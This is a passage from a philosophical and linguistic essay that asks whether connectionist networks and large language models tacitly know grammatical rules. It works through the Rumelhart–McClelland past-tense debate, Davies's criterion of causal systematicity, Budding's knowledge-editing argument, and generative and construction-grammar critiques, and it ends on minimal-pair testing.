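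Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's stem, 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, and a connection from every input unit to every output unit. To represent the order of sounds, they divided each word into overlapping triples. "Came" becomes (start, k, a), (k, a, m) and (a, m, end). Each unit stood for a combination of features that many triples share, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. The triple (k, a, m) turned on sixteen of these units, each of which also helped to code many other words, an arrangement connectionists call a distributed representation.

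An output unit added up the weights of its connections from the active input units and came on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

Here net is the total, θ is the unit's threshold, and T is a constant that sets how much chance affects the result. During training, the program compared the output with the correct past tense. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the program raised the weights from all the active input units by 1 and lowered its threshold by 1. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the program did the reverse.

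The researchers first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. After this addition, the network got worse at the common irregular verbs. For about twenty rounds, forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct forms, which then slowly recovered. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. On 86 verbs that were not in the training set, it got more than 90 per cent of the features right, where chance would give 50 per cent. Its outputs for these verbs included both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", and both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling".

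A miniature version of the model shows why the irregular forms got worse and then recovered. It has eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern turns on one unit from each of three groups (1–3, 4–6 and 7–8), which makes eighteen patterns. The rule is to keep the first two units and switch the last, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. A network trained on the exception and one regular pattern handled both fairly well. When Rumelhart and McClelland added the other sixteen, it began turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, much as a child says "comed". To get the exception right again, training had to strengthen the connections from units 1 and 4 to unit 7 and adjust other connections so that similar patterns such as 2-4-7 still followed the rule. For this reason Rumelhart and McClelland wrote that the weights for irregular verbs "do not represent these items in any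 separable way".

### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince replied that the network had not mastered the past tense. They counted 24 failures among the 72 regular verbs that were new to it. For six of the 24, including "jump" and "soak", no answer was strong enough to count. Its answers for other verbs included "squakt" for "squat", "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "typeded" for "type". The count is a little harsh, because the network also gave the correct form for 12 of the 24. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that these deficiencies were probably no greater than those of speakers with comparable experience, such as young children. Pinker and Prince answered that children grow into adults, who can all form the past tense of "soak".

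Some of the faults came from the way the network coded words, which was by the triples of sounds they contain. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". The two words contain the same triples, so the network could not have told them apart. The coding also made reversing every word, such as turning "pit" into "tip", as easy to learn as leaving every word unchanged, though no human language uses reversal in this way.

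Pinker and Prince also objected that the network treated the past tense in isolation. The ending "-ed" has three pronunciations, as in "walked", "jogged" and "sweated", and the last sound of the stem determines which one speakers use. The same pattern appears in participles and in adjectives such as "hooked" and "one-handed", and a parallel pattern governs the "-s" of plurals, possessives and verbs. Pinker and Prince explain both patterns with two general rules of English pronunciation. One makes neighbouring consonants at the end of a word agree in voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate), and the other inserts a vowel between consonants that are too similar. If a speaker had a separate network for each ending, each network would have to learn the pattern separately. By Evans and Davies's criterion, such a speaker would not know the two general rules, even if they pronounced every ending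 correctly.

The most important criticism for tacit knowledge is that Rumelhart and McClelland's network has nothing that can stand for any stem regardless of its sound. The regular rule adds an ending to a stem, whichever stem it is. Marcus (2003) calls such rules relations between variables and compares them to algebraic equations. In the network, the sounds of "walk" determine which connections produce the ending of "walked", and verbs share more of these connections the more alike they sound. The network therefore has no single state that adds the ending to every regular verb, and it can fail on a new verb that does not resemble those it was trained on. Without such a state, it did not tacitly know the regular rule in Davies's sense. Rumelhart and McClelland would probably not have objected, since they regarded the rule as only a description of the language.

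This verdict applies to one small network with no layers between input and output. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network that reads and produces a word one sound at a time. It learned its training verbs almost perfectly and gave most new regular verbs the right ending. The following year Maria Corkery and colleagues found that it matched people's preferred past tenses for invented verbs less well than an older rule-based model did. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had "won" the original debate. Better performance would not have settled it, because a network can get every past tense right whether or not its answers have a shared cause.

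Pinker and Prince allowed that networks and rules could be compatible. At one extreme, small networks might carry out the individual steps of a rule, connected as the rule requires, so that the rule would exactly describe the larger system. At the other extreme, no part or state of a network would correspond to any part of the rule, which would be only a convenient summary. They also saw possibilities in between, in which networks use symbols of an unfamiliar kind, and thought Rumelhart and McClelland's network mostly fell there.

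### Smolensky: rules as approximations

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that rules usually describe the intuitive workings of a network only approximately, as Newton's laws describe a world that obeys quantum mechanics. One of his examples is a network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. The network contains no statement of Ohm's law. Its connections act as "soft constraints", each of which favours certain combinations of features but can be outweighed by the others. The network always gives the answer that Ohm's law requires if the problem is well posed and time is unlimited, but if the information is inconsistent or time is too short, it may violate the law while satisfying as many constraints as it can.

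Smolensky thought that this explains how Chomsky's competence and performance are related. Hard rules can describe what a system would do under ideal conditions, although only soft constraints are at work inside it. He applied the idea to fluent speakers, whose knowledge of syntax he took to consist of a great many constraints that they satisfy in parallel. (People can also memorise a rule and apply it step by step, as a beginner in a foreign language does, but Smolensky regarded this as a different use of knowledge.)

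Smolensky added that explaining a network involves a "dimension shift", a change in what the parts of the explanation are about. One can explain a chess program by dividing it into smaller programs that generate and evaluate moves, and these are still about chess. But the units of a network stand for something finer than the concepts people use to describe the task. Smolensky compared this to explaining heat by the motion of molecules. For example, a network might make its verbs agree with their subjects even though none of its units stood for "subject" or "plural".

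A dimension shift does not exclude tacit knowledge. No single molecule has a temperature, but the temperature of a gas is real and has effects. Similarly, a pattern over many units could mark a subject as plural and affect every verb in the same way.

Smolensky's discussion of coffee presents a greater difficulty. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagined, as a simplification, that the units stand for features such as "upright container with a handle", "hot liquid", "burnt odour", "brown liquid with a flat top surface" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". The subtraction removes the container and leaves the other features. But the result represents coffee in a cup. Subtracting a can without coffee from a can with coffee would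 give something quite different, because ground coffee in a can is neither hot nor liquid and touches no porcelain. The patterns for coffee in different contexts resemble one another as members of a family do, and they need not all share any one part.

The same could be true of grammatical number. A network might have one pattern for the plural subject in "the keys are here", another in "the keys to the cabinet are here" and a third in "are the keys here?", with no unit that has the same activation in all three. In that case, a mechanism that depended on one fixed unit could not work for all three sentences.

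Smolensky held that the patterns' similarities lead to similar effects, so approximately equivalent patterns play nearly the same role in a network as identical symbols do in an ordinary program.

### Shared parts and separate parts

Smolensky was partly answering Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that connectionism could not explain why certain abilities go together. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This makes sense if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, because both thoughts use the same parts in a different order. As *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains, the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor". A network with one unit for each whole thought could have either thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network's representations could have the right parts,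 but they thought such a network would merely implement the traditional theory that the mind manipulates symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity is a pattern in a thinker's abilities, whereas Davies's causal systematicity is a pattern in the causes of those abilities. A speaker can have the first without the second. Evans's list speaker understands every combination of name and predicate, but no two of those abilities need share a cause. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the abilities by a shared part that is active in many thoughts, which is the kind of cause Davies requires. A network that implemented a system of symbols could therefore have tacit knowledge of rules. Their argument leaves open whether training can produce shared parts, since it shows only that being a network does not guarantee them.

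William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that distributed networks also lack *separate* parts for separate pieces of knowledge. They trained a small network to classify sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same sentences and one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and the researchers could not identify a part of either that stored a particular fact. We ordinarily assume that a person can act on one belief while holding another that could have led to the same action. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that this assumption has no clear meaning for networks like theirs. They concluded that if human minds work the same way, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

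Stich denied that speakers believe the rules stored in their language-processing mechanism, so the absence of beliefs would not by itself threaten tacit knowledge of grammar. A lack of separate states for separate rules might, because Davies expects a change to the state behind one rule to affect only the cases under that rule. But comparing weights is a poor test for separate states, because two networks can have different weights and still each have a state that marks subjects as plural, just as two programs can do the same calculation with different code. Even if every weight helps to store several rules, an experimenter may be able to change grammatical number in the activations without changing the tense of the verb.

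### Davies's argument

In papers from 1989 and 1990, Davies used the variation in distributed patterns to argue that networks of this kind do not, strictly speaking, have tacit knowledge of rules. He reasoned as follows:

1. A system tacitly knows a rule only if one mechanism helps to produce the output in every case that falls under it (causal systematicity).
2. One mechanism can respond to all these cases only if their inputs share a physical property that makes the mechanism treat them alike.
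3. In a network with distributed representations, the patterns for inputs of the same kind vary with context and do not share such a property.
4. Such a network therefore has no single mechanism for all the cases, and saying that it knows the rule is at best approximately correct.

Davies called the shared property "syntactic structure", but it need not involve grammar. If a vending machine recognises coins of one value by their weight, that weight would count. "Input structure" is a less confusing name.

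Davies's argument applies only to networks whose patterns vary as Smolensky's coffee patterns do. In the eight-unit network that switches 7 and 8, by contrast, all input patterns that contain 7 share the property of turning on the same input unit. The connection from that unit to output unit 8 helps to produce every regular switch from 7 to 8, so those outputs share a cause.

When the argument is applied to syntax, the inputs are subjects and the outputs are verb forms. It is then reasonable to require that the inputs share a property, provided the requirement applies at the right stage of processing. English speakers have to learn individually that "children" and "sheep" can be plural, and nobody expects "children" and "keys" to share a plural ending. A network could use different connections to recognise each word and still bring them to a common state before it chooses the verb. That common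 state is enough for one mechanism to select the verb forms. A later layer may therefore have the input structure that Davies requires even if the early layers lack it.

The argument depends most heavily on the claim that varying patterns have no suitable property in common. Smolensky's example shows that they may have no common *part*, meaning no group of units with the same activations every time. It doesn't follow that they have no common *property*. Suppose two units code four subjects with the following activations:

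| Subject | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the keys | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| the boxes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| the key | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| the box | −5 | 1 | −4 |

Neither unit has the same activation for both plurals, and the first unit has the same activation for "the boxes" as for "the key". But a later unit that adds the two activations, each with a weight of 1, receives 4 for each plural and −4 for each singular. This sum is as much a physical property of the network as the activation of one unit. If the later unit controls the form of the verb, the sum makes the network treat the plurals alike.

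But properties of this kind are too easy to find. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that a network like theirs can learn to link any set of patterns to arbitrary outputs if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Ten subjects coded over a thousand units will usually meet this condition. An investigator could then find weights that give the same total for any five of the ten, including a meaningless group such as "the keys", "the box" and three others chosen at random. Such a total is input structure only if the network's later computations depend on it. To support a general rule, the total must also separate plurals from singulars among subjects that the investigator did not use to find the weights.

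Davies's third step is therefore a claim about how particular networks work, and describing their representations as distributed is not enough to establish it. Budding disagrees with Davies and argues that language models can meet Davies's conditions, but whether even a small network meets them depends on what training has produced.

### Looking inside trained networks

Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to connectionism, replied that people who find no order in a network are often looking at the wrong level. His main example was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Its designers, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, measured the average activations of its hidden units (the units between input and output) for each letter-sound pairing, then grouped the pairings by how similar their activations were. Vowels fell into one large group and consonants into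 another. Networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with different final weights but much the same groups.

This is a good answer to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's comparison of weights, because networks that differ in every weight may still organise their inputs in the same way. It answers Davies less well, because an investigator can group activations by similarity even if nothing in the network responds to the groups themselves. The vowels might produce similar activations, for example, while each still affected pronunciation through a separate causal process.

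Some researchers found more definite structure. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, describes a network with ten hidden units that he and colleagues trained to classify 576 simple logical arguments by type and validity. They recorded each hidden unit's activation for every argument. One unit's activations fell into three separate bands of 192 arguments each. The average activation was 0.03 when the main connective was "or", 0.11 when it was "if … then" and 0.82 when it was "not both … and". Other units were harder to interpret, and some of their bands had no clear meaning.

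All the valid arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B", which logicians call modus ponens, produced the same combination of bands across the ten hidden units. The researchers worked out what those bands had in common and arrived at almost the textbook rule. The one substantial difference was that the network did not check whether B was negated in both places or in neither, a check its training set never required. Berkeley took these results to support the view that such networks are symbolic systems after all.

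The result shows that hidden units can have stable meanings, but it is a fairly easy case. Two fixed input units indicated the connective, so the researchers had supplied some input structure themselves. They also used a special type of unit that their method of analysis was designed for. They only recorded the activations, so they did not show that changing a band would make the network treat one kind of argument as another.

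Andrews raises the same issue about models of reading aloud. An early network by Mark Seidenberg and McClelland coded letters in overlapping triples and pronounced invented words poorly. A later one by David Plaut and McClelland did much better. Plaut and McClelland credited this mainly to a design change that let the network settle into stable patterns. But they had also given it a separate unit for each letter or letter group in each position, and Andrews thinks this may explain the whole improvement. If so, the network generalised well because its inputs already had the common parts that a rule needs.

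Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, came closer to testing what a network can learn about syntax by itself. He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences with nested relative clauses. Each word had its own input unit, but nothing in the input marked a word as singular or plural, or as a subject. Elman found that some of the directions in which the hidden activations varied most reflected the number of the subject and the depth of the nested clause. The pattern for a word also changed with its context, as Smolensky would expect. So a word's pattern could vary with context and still contain consistent grammatical information, though Elman did not alter that information to see whether the predicted verb would change.

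### Whether sharing must be exact

Another reply to Davies is that the patterns are only approximately alike, but that this does not matter. Smolensky's remark about approximately equivalent patterns suggests this reply. The voltages that stand for 1 in a computer are never exactly equal, but the computer applies one rule to all of them because its circuits respond in the same way to any voltage within a certain range. If following a rule required identical physical states, then even computers could not follow rules, and everyone agrees that they can. Davies can avoid this consequence by requiring only that the inputs share whatever property the mechanism responds to, such as a voltage within that range.

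The same allowance should apply to networks. Some variation in the patterns for plural subjects is harmless if the mechanism that selects the verb responds to all of them alike. It would matter if the pattern for "the keys" after a long relative clause still favoured "are" over "is" but no longer favoured "have" over "has". The subject's number would then affect different verbs differently, and the general rule of agreement would only approximately describe what happens in the network. Whether the network still counts as knowing the rule would depend on how much failure the criterion allows.

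## Three views of what language models know of grammar

Researchers now defend three main answers to the question of what language models know of grammar. Budding argues that the models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Many generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, reply that the models have learned the statistics of text and have no grammar. Construction grammarians reject the question's assumption that knowledge of a language consists of rules, which they think is false even of people.

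### Budding's case for tacit knowledge

Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. A system's inputs and outputs must represent something, and the system must be causally systematic and have input structure. Budding applies these conditions to an imaginary network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is causally systematic, one process handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another handles every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate.

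The inputs and outputs of language models do represent something, since words refer to things by convention. Budding agrees with Davies that distributed patterns vary with context, but she weakens his requirement that inputs of one kind share a property. For her, prompts with similar meanings need only have nearby vectors, which lets the network recognise them as similar and process them in similar ways. She thinks transformers achieve this through their embedding layer, which gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings.

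Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, on models including GPT-J, an early large language model. They first looked for where a network stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the network's activations so that it no longer predicted "Paris", then restored the original activations step by step until it did again. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to the MLP blocks in the middle layers.

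Meng and colleagues then treated one such block as a memory that receives a key and returns a value. The key is the vector at the last word of the subject ("Tower"), and the value carries information about the tower, such as its location. Suppose a matrix of weights W turns the key k into the value Wk, and an experimenter wants it to return v* instead. The simplest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

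If another prompt produces a different key q, its value changes by (kᵀq)/(kᵀk) times as much as the value for k. That fraction is close to 1 when q is close to k, and it is 0 when q is at right angles to k. (Meng and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this formula.)

After such an edit, the network usually gave the new location for reworded prompts too. When an edit had changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the network wrote that someone walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Meng and colleagues measured how often an edit carried over to rewordings (generalisation) and how often it left unrelated facts alone (specificity). Both would be 100 per cent in a perfectly systematic network. Budding describes generalisation as high and specificity as relatively high, and concludes that the edited block functions as a kind of causal common factor.

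Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2023 and found that editing elsewhere worked about as well as editing where causal tracing had located the fact. Causal tracing therefore does not always find the best place to edit. Budding accepts that the method may not reliably locate common factors, and that a single fact may involve several layers.

Overwriting a fact also does not show how the network produced its original answer. Even if the network had answered each wording of the question by a separate route, a strong new signal added at a point that all the prompts pass through could overwhelm all of those routes, and the edit would generalise perfectly. The experiments suggest that different wordings produce similar keys, which supports Budding's claim about input structure. But to show that the old answers had a common cause, an experimenter would have to find and disrupt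 whatever produced them.

### Whether nearness can replace a shared property

Nearness seems a reasonable substitute for a shared property when the inputs are rewordings of one question. It works less well for grammar, because words that are alike in meaning may differ in exactly the respect that a grammatical rule depends on. Suppose two units code four subjects as follows:

| Subject | First unit | Second unit |
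|---|---|---|
| the keys | 10 | 1 |
| the key | 10 | −1 |
| the boxes | −10 | 1 |
| the box | −10 | −1 |

"The keys" is at a distance of 2 from "the key" and 20 from "the boxes". A network that treated nearby subjects alike would group "the keys" with "the key", but agreement requires grouping it with "the boxes". The second unit separates singular from plural, so a later mechanism that responds only to that unit is unaffected by the large difference in the first. Real embeddings are probably somewhat like this, since the singular and plural of a noun appear in similar contexts.

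Nearness also does not guarantee a common cause. A machine could store a thousand subjects, each with its own verb form, and give a new subject the verb form of the nearest stored one. Subjects that were close together would usually get the same verb form, but no single state would cause all the plural verb forms.

Budding can reply that she never meant nearness to be sufficient, since she keeps causal systematicity as a separate condition. But if one mechanism responds to every plural subject, those subjects meet Davies's original condition, because they share whatever property the mechanism responds to. So Budding may be right that transformers can have tacit knowledge, but she does not need to weaken the condition to show it.

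Such a property might be what Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a "feature", a direction along which activations vary. They review evidence that models represent many things this way, though they note that researchers still debate whether the usual method of finding features is reliable. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, so the feature influenced its output. A similar direction for grammatical number would be better input structure than general similarity, because it could group "keys" with "boxes" and separate both from their singulars.

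The embedding layer also lacks much of this structure. A transformer's initial vector for "sheep" is the same in "this sheep" and "these sheep", so later layers have to combine the noun with the word before it to represent whether it is singular or plural. They must also determine whether a plural noun is the subject of the verb.

Budding's evidence about facts does not settle whether models have tacit knowledge of grammar. She relies on other work for the claim that models represent grammatical rules, and concentrates on facts. The nearest grammatical equivalent to the location of the Eiffel Tower is the fact that "keys" is plural, and changing whether a network treats one subject as singular or plural does not show whether it has a general rule of agreement. A successful edit to the rule should affect all subjects, whereas a successful edit to the Eiffel Tower's location should not change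 where the model places other landmarks.

### The generative denial

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models learn substantial grammatical structure and that linguists should study them. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) quotes and answers the commentators, some of whom strongly disagreed. Bolhuis and colleagues called the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and analyse "externalized strings of words". They hold that human language depends on a mental system that recursively generates hierarchical structures, so phrases can contain phrases without limit. Murphy and colleagues granted that models capture regularities in text but denied that the models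 infer grammar as people do.

The case for this denial goes back to an argument Chomsky published in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. Probably neither had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky thought that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English. A neural network's probabilities can also be misleading about grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, roughly 64 times the probability it gives "The ancient crustaceans expired", which is grammatical but uses rarer words.

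Some critics add that a better fit to English would prove little. Ptolemy could match the observed path of any planet by adding enough epicycles, or circles moving on circles, so the match revealed nothing about why planets move as they do. If a neural network can approximate any pattern, its fit to English may be equally uninformative. This is a version of Quine's distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by it. It is a good objection to relying on behaviour alone, but it does not apply to evidence about what happens inside a particular network.

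Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, gives a further reason for studying an internal system. What people say in ordinary conversation is appropriate to their circumstances but not caused by them. Generative linguists doubt that science can explain these choices, so they study competence, Chomsky's term for the system that makes them possible. A language model, by contrast, models the distribution of words in text that people have already produced. Carchidi concludes that models do not offer the kind of explanation that generative theory does. He may be right, but a network can have a grammar without being a good theory of one, as people do.

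Futrell and Mahowald call the reasoning behind many of these objections the "String Statistics Strawman". They reconstruct it in four steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models, like older statistical models, learn from the surface statistics of strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that surface statistics are not enough to characterise such a system.
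4. So language models do not model language in this sense.

The conclusion does not follow, because what a system learns from does not determine what it can represent. Children learn from sound, but nobody infers that they can represent only patterns of sound. A system that assigns probabilities can also have hierarchical structure. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, builds phrases from smaller phrases and gives each rule a probability.

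Experiments can test whether a given network has such structure, and their results have varied. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a shortcut based on word order instead of a rule based on sentence structure. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues showed that models could learn the structural rule from the same data with a different, more realistic training objective. The 2018 result therefore does not show that networks in general cannot learn such rules. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that models sometimes parse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do.

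Critics also argue that a model that can learn "impossible" languages, with rules no human language has, cannot be informative about human grammar. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2024 study they co-wrote with Kallini and others, in which every impossible variant tested was harder for models to learn than English. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Neither result bears directly on tacit knowledge, because a system that could learn impossible rules just as well as English ones might still tacitly know the English ones.

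Much of the exchange is about whether models resemble people. Resnik asked why, if aliens had learned language by reading, anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. But by Davies's criterion, the aliens could tacitly know the rule of agreement even if their mechanism were quite unlike ours, because the criterion requires causes to be shared in the right pattern, whatever the parts are like.

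Generative theory does not require denying that language models know grammar. McCoy, another commentator, thinks the models may succeed precisely because they have learned structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and worth testing, though they regard the models' success so far as a victory for theories that explain grammar by exposure to language use. Budding and the generative critics therefore disagree partly about whether having a grammar requires the human language faculty, a question that experiments on networks cannot settle.

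Futrell and Mahowald set a less demanding standard than Davies. They treat grammatical structures as "real patterns", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so the brain probably has no separate item for that belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps to predict what they will do. Similarly, a grammar might explain a model's behaviour without corresponding neatly to any one mechanism. By that standard, the grammar could be real even if no two sentences under one of its rules shared the cause that Davies requires.

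### Constructions instead of rules

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, think that both sides are wrong about what a speaker learns. They describe a language as a large network of constructions, which include words, idioms and sentence patterns. Each construction is a learned pairing of a form with a range of functions. A rule, as they use the term, contains only variables, accepts anything of the right grammatical category and does not depend on context or frequency. A construction can include particular words and restrict in many ways what fills its slots, and similar constructions influence how speakers use it.

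Their example is "X is the new Y", as in "Orange is the new black". Speakers can extend the pattern to new cases, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil". But X must now have the cultural role that Y once had, so "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense. "Black is the old orange" also differs in meaning from "Orange is the new black", although a simple logical translation would treat them as equivalent. A rule that let any noun fill either slot would capture neither the restriction on X and Y nor this difference in meaning.

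Rules of the usual kind also allow sentences that speakers avoid. "Tell him the problem" is good English, but speakers avoid "explain him the problem", which has the same form. People's judgments also come in degrees, even for example sentences from linguistics textbooks. In a 2023 study by Dentella and colleagues, models did badly when scored against fixed labels of "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". Jennifer Hu and colleagues later compared the models' probabilities with the human judgments from the same study and found a strong positive correlation.

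Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that failing a test of rules need not count against either people or models. One such test checked whether models that had learned from sentences like "Jane gave the cake to John" could handle "Jane gave John the cake". The models did poorly, but people do not treat the two forms as interchangeable either. Their choice depends on the verb, their dialect and what the listener already knows. But people's departures from rules do not excuse every failure by a model. To show that a failure is humanlike, researchers need to find that people have trouble with the same sentences.

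The argument is less persuasive for agreement than for "explain him the problem". A speaker who learns that a "blurk" is some kind of object can say "the blurks are here" with no experience of how English speakers use the word. Agreement has exceptions, such as "six months is all I need", where a plural phrase names a single stretch of time. But speakers could have a general mechanism for agreement and a separate one for amounts. Weissweiler and colleagues allow for this, since they accept rule-like constructions as a limiting case.

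Weissweiler and colleagues' view also conflicts less with Davies's criterion than the title of their paper suggests. A single state could help to produce every use of "X is the new Y", and Davies would count it as a causal common factor for that construction. If grammar is a network of overlapping constructions, the mirror constraint requires overlapping causes, with closely related constructions sharing more of them than distant ones. Weissweiler and colleagues do reject the expectation that a few mechanisms, operating regardless of particular words and contexts, will account for most of the language.

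### What models learn not to say

If speakers have no rule against "explain him the problem", construction grammarians need another explanation for why speakers avoid it. Many favour statistical preemption, in which a child who often hears "donated the books to the library" where "donated the library the books" would have served the same purpose infers that the second form is not available. A rival explanation, entrenchment, is that often hearing "donate" in any established pattern makes people less willing to use it in a new one.

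Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested 14 models on 120 combinations of verbs and constructions. They measured the surprisal of each word, −log₂ of its probability, and compared the averages for the two forms:

ΔS = average surprisal of the unconventional form − average surprisal of the conventional form

In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, ΔS was 2.41 bits per word for verbs like "donate" that strongly favour one form, and 0.33 for verbs like "give" that allow both. Across 80 verbs, ΔS correlated with human preferences at 0.79. It was also larger for verbs with a clear competing form (2.36) than for equally frequent verbs without one (0.91), which preemption predicts but entrenchment does not.

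Guo and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on altered data. Tripling the frequency of the conventional form for ten verbs raised ΔS by 0.73, whereas tripling that of the unconventional form lowered it by only 0.29. They took this difference to support preemption, though they admitted that it might arise because conventional forms dominated the original training data.

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object that ΔS can rise without the bad form becoming less probable. Training on "donated the books to the library" makes that form more probable, which raises ΔS by itself. They therefore measured only the probability of the bad form. They trained small transformers from scratch on about 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, including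 "laugh", they removed sentences such as "Tom made me laugh" from one version of the data and an equal number of other uses of the verb from another. If "made me laugh" preempts "laughed me", models trained without "made me laugh" should assign "laughed me" a higher probability.

For most of the verbs, the models gave sentences like "laughed me" a lower probability. Wang, Shi and Misra suggest that verbs such as "boil", which appear both in "she boiled the water" and in "she got the water to boil", teach the models that a verb used in one pattern can be used in the other. "Made me laugh" would then make "laughed me" more probable. When the researchers removed sentences like "made me laugh" for all verbs at once, they found a weak effect in the direction that preemption predicts. The results for single verbs depend on few examples, since "smile" occurred in this pattern only 15 times. When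 Wang, Shi and Misra applied Guo and colleagues' measure to the same models, three of the verbs did seem to show preemption, which supports their objection to the measure.

If exposure to one pattern makes a model more likely to accept another, the two may depend on a shared state, much as Evans expected that learning about one sentence would affect others. Wang, Shi and Misra also found that when a model was trained on a sentence such as "Tom made me laugh", its errors on both patterns tended to rise or fall together. But their test sentences for the two patterns shared most of their words, so the model may have been learning only how to use "laugh".

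Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, also found that models differ from people. Larger models could interpret words stretched beyond their usual use, as in "I drank the bottle", even when the words were invented. But even the largest models showed no preemption with invented words. English speakers, for example, say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and in earlier experiments they also avoided putting invented adjectives of the same type before a noun. Bonial and colleagues say the models fail because text records the combinations people used and not the ones they avoided. People face the same difficulty and overcome it, so at least some of the models' departures from rules are not humanlike.

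### What divides the three views

The disagreements turn on four questions:

1. What can behaviour show? Budding holds that outputs cannot distinguish a common mechanism from a memorised list when both give the same answers. Guo and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their results fit either competition between constructions or abstract generalisations about classes of verb. Behaviour is more informative on sentences that a list could not contain, such as those with invented words.

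2. Do the sentences that fall under a grammatical pattern share a cause inside the model? Davies and Budding require one for tacit knowledge, while Futrell and Mahowald allow a pattern to be real without one. A generative critic who says that models have only string statistics should expect experimenters to find no internal states that work like grammatical categories or structures.

3. How widely do any such causes extend? One mechanism might serve "the keys" alone, all plural subjects in simple statements, or questions and relative clauses as well. Construction grammarians expect sharing to be partial and to follow similarity, whereas a general rule of agreement requires one mechanism to choose the verb form in all these cases.

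4. How strictly must the mechanism match the rule? Futrell and Mahowald point out that if having a grammar required a circuit that carried it out exactly, human brains would probably fail too. But a standard that tolerated any amount of failure would credit a network with rules that its behaviour only roughly fits. A reasonable standard has to say how many exceptions a mechanism may have, and of what kind, before a narrower rule describes it better.

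## What new words and minimal pairs can show

Someone who had only memorised sentences would not know what to do with a word they had never met. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko used this to test whether children have grammatical rules. She showed them a picture of an invented creature and said "This is a wug", then showed them two and asked them to finish "Now there are two ...". Children who answered "wugs" could not have been repeating a plural they had heard, so they must have had a way of forming plurals that works for new nouns.

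Nonce sentences test language models in the same way. They use invented words or combine words implausibly, so they are very unlikely to appear in a model's training text. A model that gets them right is not relying on a bare list of sentences.

A minimal pair isolates one grammatical contrast. Given "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here", a model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. This pair is fairly hard because "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's and can draw the verb into error. Here are some made-up probabilities for it:

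| | "are" | "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, after "the keys to the cabinet" | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| "here", after that verb | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Product | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |

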